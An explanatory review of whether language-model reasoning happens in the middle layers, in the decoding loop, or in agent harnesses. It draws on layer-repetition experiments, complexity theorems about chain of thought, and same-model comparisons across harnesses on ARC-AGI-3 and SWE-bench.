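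The results for four models on GSM8K depend heavily on the definition. Layers are numbered from 0, and each percentage is the share of the stack up to and including that layer.

| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | KL below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 (43%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
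| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 30 (65%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 57 (91%) | 59 (94%) |

Measured by the cosine, a quarter to a half of the network, or more, is refining its output, but measured by the logit lens, only the last few layers are. On the logit lens measure, most of the last third is still building features, which would support the late-layer view. Removing layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ruins arithmetic, and that layer comes after the first transition but before the other two. Whether it reasons or refines therefore depends partly on the definition used.

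The logit-lens estimates are probably too late, though, because the lens misses some of the information in the middle layers. Hu and colleagues also warn that these two measures are unstable. For one 28-layer model, the KL version puts the transition at layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems.

The cosine version works better, and its results match the earlier finding about difficulty. In Qwen2.5-32B, the transition comes at layer 43 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and at layer 46 on both GSM8K and the 2024 AIME. Hu and colleagues also found no increase in models trained to think at length.

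### Running the middle twice

Several experiments published in 2026 ran part of the layer stack twice instead of skipping layers, without retraining the model. If the middle layers do the reasoning, a second pass through them might improve it.

The best-known method is RYS ("Repeat Your Self"), which Ng (2026) applied to the 80-layer Qwen2-72B in *LLM Neuroanatomy*. The model runs layers 0 to 51, goes back to layer 45, and continues to the top, so layers 45 to 51 run twice. Ng found this block by testing all 3,240 possible blocks. He scored each on 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, and on questions about how people in a social scene would feel. The model had to answer without written working, and nearly correct numbers earned partial credit.

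A fine-tuned Qwen2-72B with this block repeated reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six tests that the search had not used. Five of the six scores rose. Relative to the original scores, MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, rose by 17.7%, and hard MATH problems rose by 8.2%, from about 36 to 39 points. The average of the six tests rose by about 1.1 points.

Repeating a single middle layer almost always made this model worse, and useful blocks in other models had sharp boundaries. Ng concluded that the middle layers form circuits that work only as a whole. The results in the follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, Ng retested the best candidates for repetition on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenes. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the social score by 0.101 on a scale from 0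 to 1, but repeating layer 33 alone raised it by 0.095. Both changes raised the arithmetic score by less than 0.03.

The retest also shows how noisy the searches are. On the original 16 scenes, no single-layer repeat raised the social score by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised it by seven times that much on the larger set. The winning block's combined gain in the search was 0.21, but nothing tested on the larger sets exceeded 0.13. Picking the best of thousands of configurations on 16 questions favours those that scored well by chance, so the results from the larger sets are more reliable.

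A programmer who goes by xlayn replicated the method on other models in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026). xlayn repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B and tested it on 50 questions per task. Logical deduction rose from 22% to 76%, GSM8K from 48% to 64%, and MBPP, a programming test, from 72% to 78%. The gain in logical deduction, from 11 correct answers to 38, is far too large to be chance, but the gains of eight questions on GSM8K and three on MBPP could be. However, guessing would score about 22% on logical deduction with five options, so the unmodified model may have been failing to give its answers in the expected format. In that case, the extra layers may have improved the model's formatting more than its reasoning.

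### What a repeated block can show

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) found the useful blocks in the first quarter of the stack or at the very end, not reliably in the middle. The main block was layers 6 to 10 in the 40-layer Phi-4, and a published result put it at layers 7 to 9 in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The benefit also did not hold up as models grew. On the same 250 reasoning questions, repeating layers raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 49.2% to 54.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.4% to 48.8%.

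Mistral-7B's results show how small tests can mislead. Repeating three early layers raised its score on a short reasoning probe from 29.4% to 70.6%, but lowered its score on the 250 questions from 52.8% to 47.2%. The probe's percentages are consistent with a set of 17 questions. If the probe is that small, the 5.88-point gain that Panuganti reports for Phi-4's reasoning comes from one more correct answer.

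A deeper objection is that repeating a block of layers may test whether its input and output formats match more than whether it reasons. Running a block twice means feeding its output back in as input, which works only if the two have a similar format. The first layers convert tokens into an internal format and the last ones convert it back, so repeating either should fail, whether or not the layers between them reason. Ng gives much the same explanation for why the middle layers can be repeated. Ng also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of four sentences and found that, from about layer 10 to layer 50, sentences with the same content in English and Chinese were more alike than sentences in the same language with different content. That supports a middle region organised by meaning, but none of the sentences posed a problem to solve, so the comparison did not test reasoning.

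Sceptics have also suggested that the second pass disrupts something that was hurting the model's performance, such as a bad habit from later training. Removing the block would help to test this. If the score also rose without the block, the block was probably harmful, whereas a fall would suggest that it was useful.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition usually makes models worse. Their explanation is that the layers above the block learned to receive the result of one pass, and a second full pass overshoots it. They got better results by dividing the update into $K$ smaller steps, where $g$ stands for the whole block:

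$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(g(x_k) - x_k\bigr)$$

With $K = 2$, the model applies half of the block's update, recomputes the update, and applies half of the new one. The total change is roughly that of one ordinary pass, so this is more like doing the same step carefully than reasoning twice. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, applying this to layers 12 to 15 raised the average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Widening the block to six layers lowered the average by 0.82, and using all 28 lowered it by almost 28. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from a stabilised form of repetition.

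Chen and colleagues found the largest and most reliable gains on multiple-choice tests that rely on knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro. If reasoning happened specifically in the middle layers, one would expect the largest gains in mathematics.

The test closest to a thinking model also gave the least encouraging result. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added nine layer passes to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 36 layers, without training it. Its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K ($p = 0.06$) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500 ($p = 0.74$), but neither gain was statistically significant. In Ng's search, models could not write out their working, so a second pass through the middle layers was the only extra computation they had. A model that writes out its solution already runs through all its layers again for each token,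 which may be why nine more layer passes added so little.

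## The case for the decoding loop

Each layer runs only once per token, so a model that must answer immediately can perform no more steps in a row than it has layers, however it divides the work among them. The decoding loop removes this limit by feeding each sampled token back into the first layer. On this view, the layers compute the individual steps, but a long chain of steps is possible only because the loop connects one pass through the layers to the next. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from tests of the same model with and without written reasoning.

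### Five cups and forty swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a model must read a list of 40 swaps and give the final order. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping places 1 and 5 gives ECADB. The order of the swaps matters, since the same three in reverse give CEBDA.

The task is easy for a model that writes down the row after each swap. For each new row, it finds the previous row and the next swap in the text, copies three letters and exchanges the other two. The solution takes 200 tokens at one token per letter, and the layers that handled the first swap can handle the fortieth in the same way.

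A model that answers in one pass has to combine all 40 swaps within its layers. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, which is too few to apply one swap per layer but enough in principle to merge the swaps in pairs. Two neighbouring swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so one layer could merge the 40 swaps into 20 rearrangements, the next could merge those into 10, and so on through 5, 3 and 2 to 1, for a total of six rounds. The network would have to encode the result of combining any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, which makes 14,400 cases.

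The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, from 10 for a thousand swaps to 20 for a million. A network has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails once the list is long enough, whereas a model that writes out its steps just needs more tokens. The theorems suggest that no method can handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, where depth is the longest path from input to output. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and their number may grow polynomially with the input length. These problems are highly parallel, because a longer input requires more gates but no more rounds. In the class NC¹, the depth can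 grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it did when merging the swaps, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the proof in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A small, fixed-depth circuit can imitate each part of a layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit also has fixed depth.

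Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this limit to basic mathematics. They assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and do all arithmetic modulo a prime, so each number is a single token. Under these assumptions, for any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial $Q$, there is a length $n$ such that no transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of size at most $Q(n)$ can evaluate every arithmetic expression up to that length without writing out its working. The same holds for solving systems of linear equations. If the transformer may write out its working, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, with five attention heads per layer and vectors whose size does not depend on $n$. Each line of the working carries out one operation and copies the rest, as a pupil's would.

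A theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers the cup problem. The task is to decide whether a list of $n$ rearrangements of five objects returns them to their starting order. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can do this in one pass for every $n$, even if its vectors grow polynomially with $n$ and its numbers have $\log n$ bits. A fixed-depth transformer can do it with constant-precision numbers if it writes a number of tokens proportional to $n$. Allowing only swaps makes the task no easier in this sense, because any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps.

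Their general theorem says that for any polynomial $T$,

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with on the order of $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the set that a transformer of fixed depth can solve by writing on the order of $T(n)$ tokens, with vectors of size $O(\log n)$ and constant precision. The proof uses one token per gate. The vector that marks each position specifies the next gate and its two inputs, attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the MLP computes the result. The loop then returns the result to the bottom of the stack so that a later gate can use it. The theorem allows different weights for each input length, which is a considerable idealisation because a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

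Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the number of written tokens, $t(n)$, to the time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Whatever a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do by writing $t(n)$ tokens. A Turing machine with memory of about $t(n) + \log n$ can do whatever such a transformer can. A separate upper bound puts the time a Turing machine needs at roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$. The first result assumes idealised attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, positions that cannot attend to themselves, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The two upper bounds, on memory and time, hold with or without these assumptions.

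| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about $\log n$ | only problems that a machine can solve with about $\log n$ memory |
| proportional to $n$ | every regular language, and nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The cup problem is a regular language with 120 states. Writing only about $\log n$ tokens adds little because, as Li and colleagues point out, a circuit can try every possible text of that length in parallel and keep the consistent one. The benefit therefore depends on how fast the working grows with the size of the problem, and a brief explanation before the answer may add almost no computing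 power.

Theorists have since removed some of the idealisations. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit. They also report that Bavandpour and colleagues proved in 2025 that several natural problems require a chain of thought of a certain minimum length, at least for simplified attention. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on a result by Chiang to argue that a softmax transformer of fixed depth probably can't determine in one pass whether two points in a graph are connected. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) extends the limit to a simpler search. Given two separate chains of links and a starting point on one of them, such a transformer cannot always find the end of that chain in one pass, again assuming that TC⁰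 ≠ NC¹.

Some limits on a single pass don't depend on unproven conjectures. Li and colleagues proved that if a model's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do in real models, a single pass can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. These circuits lack majority gates and can't tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. Chen, Peng and Wu proved another such limit in 2024, for networks that must compose a series of functions. But Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that this second limit would start to apply to Qwen2.5-7B only at prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

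That figure points to the main weakness of the theoretical case. The theorems guarantee failure on sufficiently long inputs, but most do not specify the length, and they do not show that a competition problem is too long for one pass through 36 or 64 layers. They also prove that suitable weights exist, but as Merrill and Sabharwal note, this does not prove that training can find them.

Li and colleagues tested the second point by training small transformers from scratch. On rearrangements of five objects, models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could learn the task well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so as a control they trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements without feeding them back in. These models did much worse than those with the loop, especially when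 they had few layers. On addition modulo 7, a parallel problem, shallow models trained the same way as the control did well at moderate lengths. The loop therefore helped where the theory predicts it should, although these were small networks trained on one task each.

### 320,000 steps through a narrow channel

Consider a model with 64 layers that writes 5,000 tokens of working. In a single pass, no chain of computation can be longer than 64 layers. A longer prompt doesn't help, because attention only carries results upwards. With the loop, a chain can run up the stack, out through the sampled token and back in at the bottom, 5,000 times:

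$$64 \times 5{,}000 = 320{,}000$$

A stack without a loop would need 320,000 layers to match this.

The number is an upper limit, and real reasoning surely uses far fewer sequential steps. Much of a thinking text is predictable wording, and Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a model's layers contributes little that later tokens can use through attention. If only one token in ten passes on a result that a later step needs, and only half of the layers do useful work on it, that still leaves 16,000 sequential steps, 250 times as many as one pass allows.

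However, each token carries only about 17 bits from the last layer back to the first. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* that an internal vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits, so all 5,000 tokens together carry at most about as much as two such vectors.

How much this matters depends on the problem. An arrangement of five cups takes less than 7 bits to specify, so it would fit easily into one token, but a model tracking dozens of changing quantities must spread them over many tokens.

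In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) found that Qwen3-32B's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was about a tenth as high in worked solutions to school mathematics problems as in Wikipedia text. Even a predictable token can be useful when the loop passes it back. The list of swaps completely determines the fortieth row of cups, so in one sense writing the row adds no information, but it saves the lower layers from working through the 40 swaps again.

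### The same weights with and without working

Kurtulush tested three models on the same questions under two conditions. In the first, the model had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, a programming test. In the second, it could reason step by step for up to 2,048 tokens. Each model had the same weights in both conditions and always chose the most probable token. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for direct answers and then for step-by-step reasoning.

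| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

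Writing out the working raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on mathematics, but never by more than 5 points on the two tests of knowledge and science.

Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers to GSM8K problems got worse as the number of steps increased. It got 54% right on problems that need two or three calculations, 18% on those with four to six, and one of 14 on those with seven or more. With working, it stayed above 90% throughout. A general lack of mathematical skill would not produce this pattern, since the same model can do the calculations when it writes them down. Memorised answers don't explain it either, since the gain from working was still 60 to 65 points in all three models when the problems had new names and numbers.

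An older experiment that Kurtulush cites makes it less likely that these ordinary chat models do worse when answering at once only because they practised step-by-step answers in training. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. It scored 20.6% when trained to write solutions but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

The results show that these particular weights can't do in one pass what they can do over many, but not that the models reached a limit of the architecture. Kurtulush treats GSM8K as inherently serial in the theorists' sense, but complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the input. A problem with eight steps should fit into 64 layers, as the 40 swaps would.

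The comparison also can't separate the effect of total computation from that of the number of sequential steps, because a model that writes more increases both. Kurtulush acknowledges this limitation.

Larger models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out. In a December 2025 post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long a skilled human would need for the math problems that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact number of minutes.

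Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 problems, mostly easy ones from school competitions, directly and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Adding meaningless filler text before the answer raised the direct score only to 51%, which suggests that most of the gain depends on what the model writes and not just on the extra passes. Better-known competition problems were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of them directly regardless of difficulty, a sign that it had memorised many of them. Memorised answers inflate the direct score, so popular tests can make the loop look less important than it is.

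The steady growth in the direct score counts against any claim that reasoning as such requires the loop, because newer models do in one pass what older ones had to write out. Still, even a strong model got about twice as many of these fairly easy problems right when it could write before answering.

### When more thinking does not help

One explanation for the flat results on MMLU and ARC-Challenge is that writing out the working adds little when a question needs few steps. Raising the effort setting of gpt-oss likewise helped far more on the AIME than on MMLU. However, the models already scored between 82% and 95% on ARC-Challenge when they answered directly, which left little room for improvement, and they may have seen some of the questions in training.

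Writing out reasoning can also lower scores, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored almost 29 points lower on HumanEval when it reasoned before answering. Kurtulush reports this drop as unexplained. The programming results need caution anyway, because the smallest model beat the largest by 12 points when answering directly, and Qwen2.5-32B's direct-answer scores by difficulty imply about 16% overall, while the main results report 62%.

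Errors compound over written steps too. At 99% accuracy per swap, a model gets all 40 swaps right only 67% of the time. Unnecessary steps add to this risk.

Nadgir and colleagues derived a point at which thinking should stop helping. They treat each answer as a choice among $N$ possibilities and show that, under their assumptions, the error grows in proportion to $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs effectively vary. If the model instead makes $n$ choices in a row among $m$ options each, with $m^n = N$, the errors of the individual choices add up to

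$$\text{error} \propto n \, m^{2/d}$$

Suppose $d = 4$ and there are 4,096 possible answers. The relative error is 64 for a direct answer, 16 for two choices among 64 options, 11.3 for four choices among eight, and 17 for twelve choices between two. With only four possible answers, splitting the choice in two raises the error from 2 to 2.8. In general, the best number of options per step is $e^{d/2}$, and splitting a task into choices with fewer options than that increases the error.

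This theory does not account for a model checking its work and correcting mistakes, so it is better at explaining why an optimum exists than at predicting where it lies for a thinking model. It also gives a different reason why the loop helps. Nadgir and colleagues argue that a series of small choices is easier to learn from limited data than one large choice, whereas according to the theorems, some problems need more sequential steps than one pass allows. The GSM8K results are compatible with both explanations, and both require the model to feed its earlier choices back in.

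### A few lines of code

The decoding loop is only a few lines of code and contains no mathematics, and the weights determine the probability of every token it returns. It may therefore seem strange to say that the reasoning happens in the loop.

This objection is correct about where each step happens, and the proofs support it. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the weights contain the rules of the Turing machine, the text records what the machine has written on its tape, and the loop only passes that record back. In the cup problem, too, the swap of the two letters happens in the layers.

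But the objection doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions. Qwen2.5-32B scored 40% on GSM8K in one and 94% in the other with the same weights. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer network that can evaluate long expressions with the loop. If their assumption holds, no five-layer network of reasonable size can do so at every length without it.

In the theorems, the gain comes from feedback in general, which need not pass through written words. Zhu and colleagues survey models that run the same layers repeatedly or pass internal vectors forward instead of tokens. Such a model could gain serial steps without producing thinking text. In a standard transformer, however, the extra steps have to come from the decoding loop.

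The decoding loop makes serial steps available but doesn't determine how the model uses them. An untrained network in the same loop would run through its layers just as many times, so the number of steps can't by itself explain why a thinking model reasons well. Hagendorff (2025) argues that reinforcement learning teaches thinking models to spread small steps over many tokens instead of making large leaps internally.

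## The case for the agent harness

In an agent, the harness supplies much of the text that the decoding loop feeds to the network, and some people conclude that this software now matters more than the model's weights. The venture capitalist Tunguz writes in *aftermarket harnesses* that "AI harnesses have more impact on performance than the models". The main example is a test by the security company Endor Labs, in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 87.2% in Cursor's. *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports on a session at the start-up investor Y Combinator titled "Why the Harness Matters More Than the Model".

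Researchers can test the claim by changing the harness while keeping the model the same. Many did so in 2026, and the differences they found range from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 adapter changed

The most widely quoted result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares a player's efficiency with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives the September 2026 scores of one model in two harnesses:

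| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

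The adapter and the standard harness differ in how much of the model's earlier work carries over from one move to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning available to it, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The adapter did not give the model a calculator or a search engine. ARC Prize's testing policy allows no code execution or web search unless ARC Prize states otherwise.

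OpenAI had the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

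I would expect a result like this if the decoding loop carries the reasoning.

In the cup problem, this would be like erasing the row of cups after every swap and leaving only the list of swaps, so the model had to start again from the first swap each time. Software that stopped erasing the row would raise the score greatly, even though it performed none of the swaps itself.

The scores with effort set to none fit this explanation less well, because a model at that setting should have little private reasoning to keep. But it still writes something on each of a game's many turns, so the saved conversation may itself serve as written reasoning. ARC Prize did not test this. Its scores also come from single runs, which may be why Astra did worse in the standard harness at low effort than at none.

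Scores on the same benchmark also depend heavily on the model. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. This 55-point gap is larger than the gap between Astra's scores in its two harnesses, although Astra could have gained at most 37 points by switching. Huxiu reports that in a third harness, Prime Agent, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public games and a model called Terra scored 25.7%.

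### Patches that did not apply

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference on 350 real software issues in eight programming languages. They ran the model GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw harness with two versions of the adapter that connects the harness to the test. The model resolved 19.3% of the issues with a bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one, averaged over three runs. An earlier version of the paper reported 19.1% and 73.4%.

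With the bare adapter, the model had to write its solution as a patch, which lists every changed line with line numbers and surrounding code. A small formatting error can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the model's patches failed to apply. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, which reduced these failures to below 1.5%.

Under the bare adapter, about 62% of the patches that applied resolved the issue (19.3 out of 30.9). If the unusable ones contained equally good solutions, the format alone accounts for about 43 points of the 52-point gain. This is a rough estimate, since the patches that applied may have come from easier issues. Still, most of the gain probably came from delivering solutions the model could already find.

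Zheng and colleagues also compared seven harnesses that all had a full adapter. The gap between the best and the worst was 24 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points with each of two other models. GenericAgent, a harness built to use few tokens, always scored worst. Without it and a version evolved from it, the gap shrinks to 10 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and to 4 and 6 points with the other two models. By comparison, changing the model within Hermes Agent, the best harness for all three models, moved the score by up to 19 points.

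### When every harness works

Small differences between harnesses are hard to interpret because agents' scores vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that when each set-up was run ten times without changes, scores for the same set-up differed by up to 6 points.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) built this variation into their comparison. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and reran many of the same combinations. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions and many tools. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never trims the conversation.

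On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also checked whether each harness had tasks it reliably solved when another failed. In 12 cases, two harnesses had different outcomes on a task in both of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases and the successful harness switched in 7, about what chance would produce. When two models had different outcomes in both runs, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. These are small numbers from two Qwen models, but they suggest that most differences between harnesses were noise.

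A larger set of 445 tasks gave tighter limits. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Eight of the twelve single-model comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 attempts, its response reached the length limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. Responses in Claude Code hit a limit in 52 attempts, but that harness prompted the model to continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set. It is hard to divide the credit between model and harness when a harness's effect reverses from one model to another.

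*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a company's model works best in that company's harness. On 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in a neutral one, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's harness, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Both intervals are wide enough to include a useful advantage for either harness.

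Arjmandi's average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from existing code repositories and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs replication, but it shows how large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Each model's scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and the interval for the largest difference ran from −18 to 0. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, though part of that may reflect how each harness counts tokens. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions, which removes one way harnesses normally differ.

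Most of those tokens are repeated input rather than extra thinking. Each time a harness calls the model, it resends the conversation along with fixed instructions and tool descriptions. Liu and Han measured the fixed part at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks.

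Even Tunguz (2026) reports evidence against the claim. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* describes a Berkeley study in which none of 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a statistically significant difference in quality. According to Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, the study used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and repeated each task three times, so it could easily have missed differences of a few points.

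### Weak models and short memories

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing a harness that breaks something with one that works. Deleted reasoning and unusable patches hurt a model's performance far more than a switch between two working harnesses. It is unclear whether this explains the Endor Labs result, but Arjmandi tested the same model, GPT-5.5, and found almost no average difference between OpenAI's harness and a neutral one.

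How much a model benefits from its own harness also seems to depend on the model's strength. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analysed a company's scores for 13 models, each tested in its own harness and in a generic one with only a command line. GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6% in the generic harness, while the much stronger Fable 5.2 went from 73.4% to 73.0% and Opus 5.5 rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. The trend is suggestive ($p = 0.051$), but a general index of model ability explains only 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

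Older scores show the same pattern. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its maker's harness. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding scores are 74.2% and 76.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 82.0% in mini-SWE-agent, 29 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without a more elaborate harness.

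Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, compared a stronger and a weaker model on a single job, building a web service with many rules for handling failures. Each model attempted it ten times with a harness for checking behaviour and ten times without. The harness supplied formal specifications, worked examples of the failure cases and instructions for testing against them. A separate program then ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents had not seen. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives the results:

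| Model | Passed without harness | Passed with harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

For Sol, the harness used about 10.5 times as many tokens and produced no improvement that the tests could detect. Luna's improvement was too large to attribute to chance. Yet Luna's rejected attempts still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Typical faults were a wrong status code after a timeout and a misnamed setting. Jain concludes that the harness made Luna reliable at something it could already do. The experiment covers one service with an unusually detailed brief, and both models might behave differently on a job that neither can do without the harness.

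Harnesses also make a large difference when memory is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One configuration kept the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a much larger context, the two configurations performed about equally well on these tasks.

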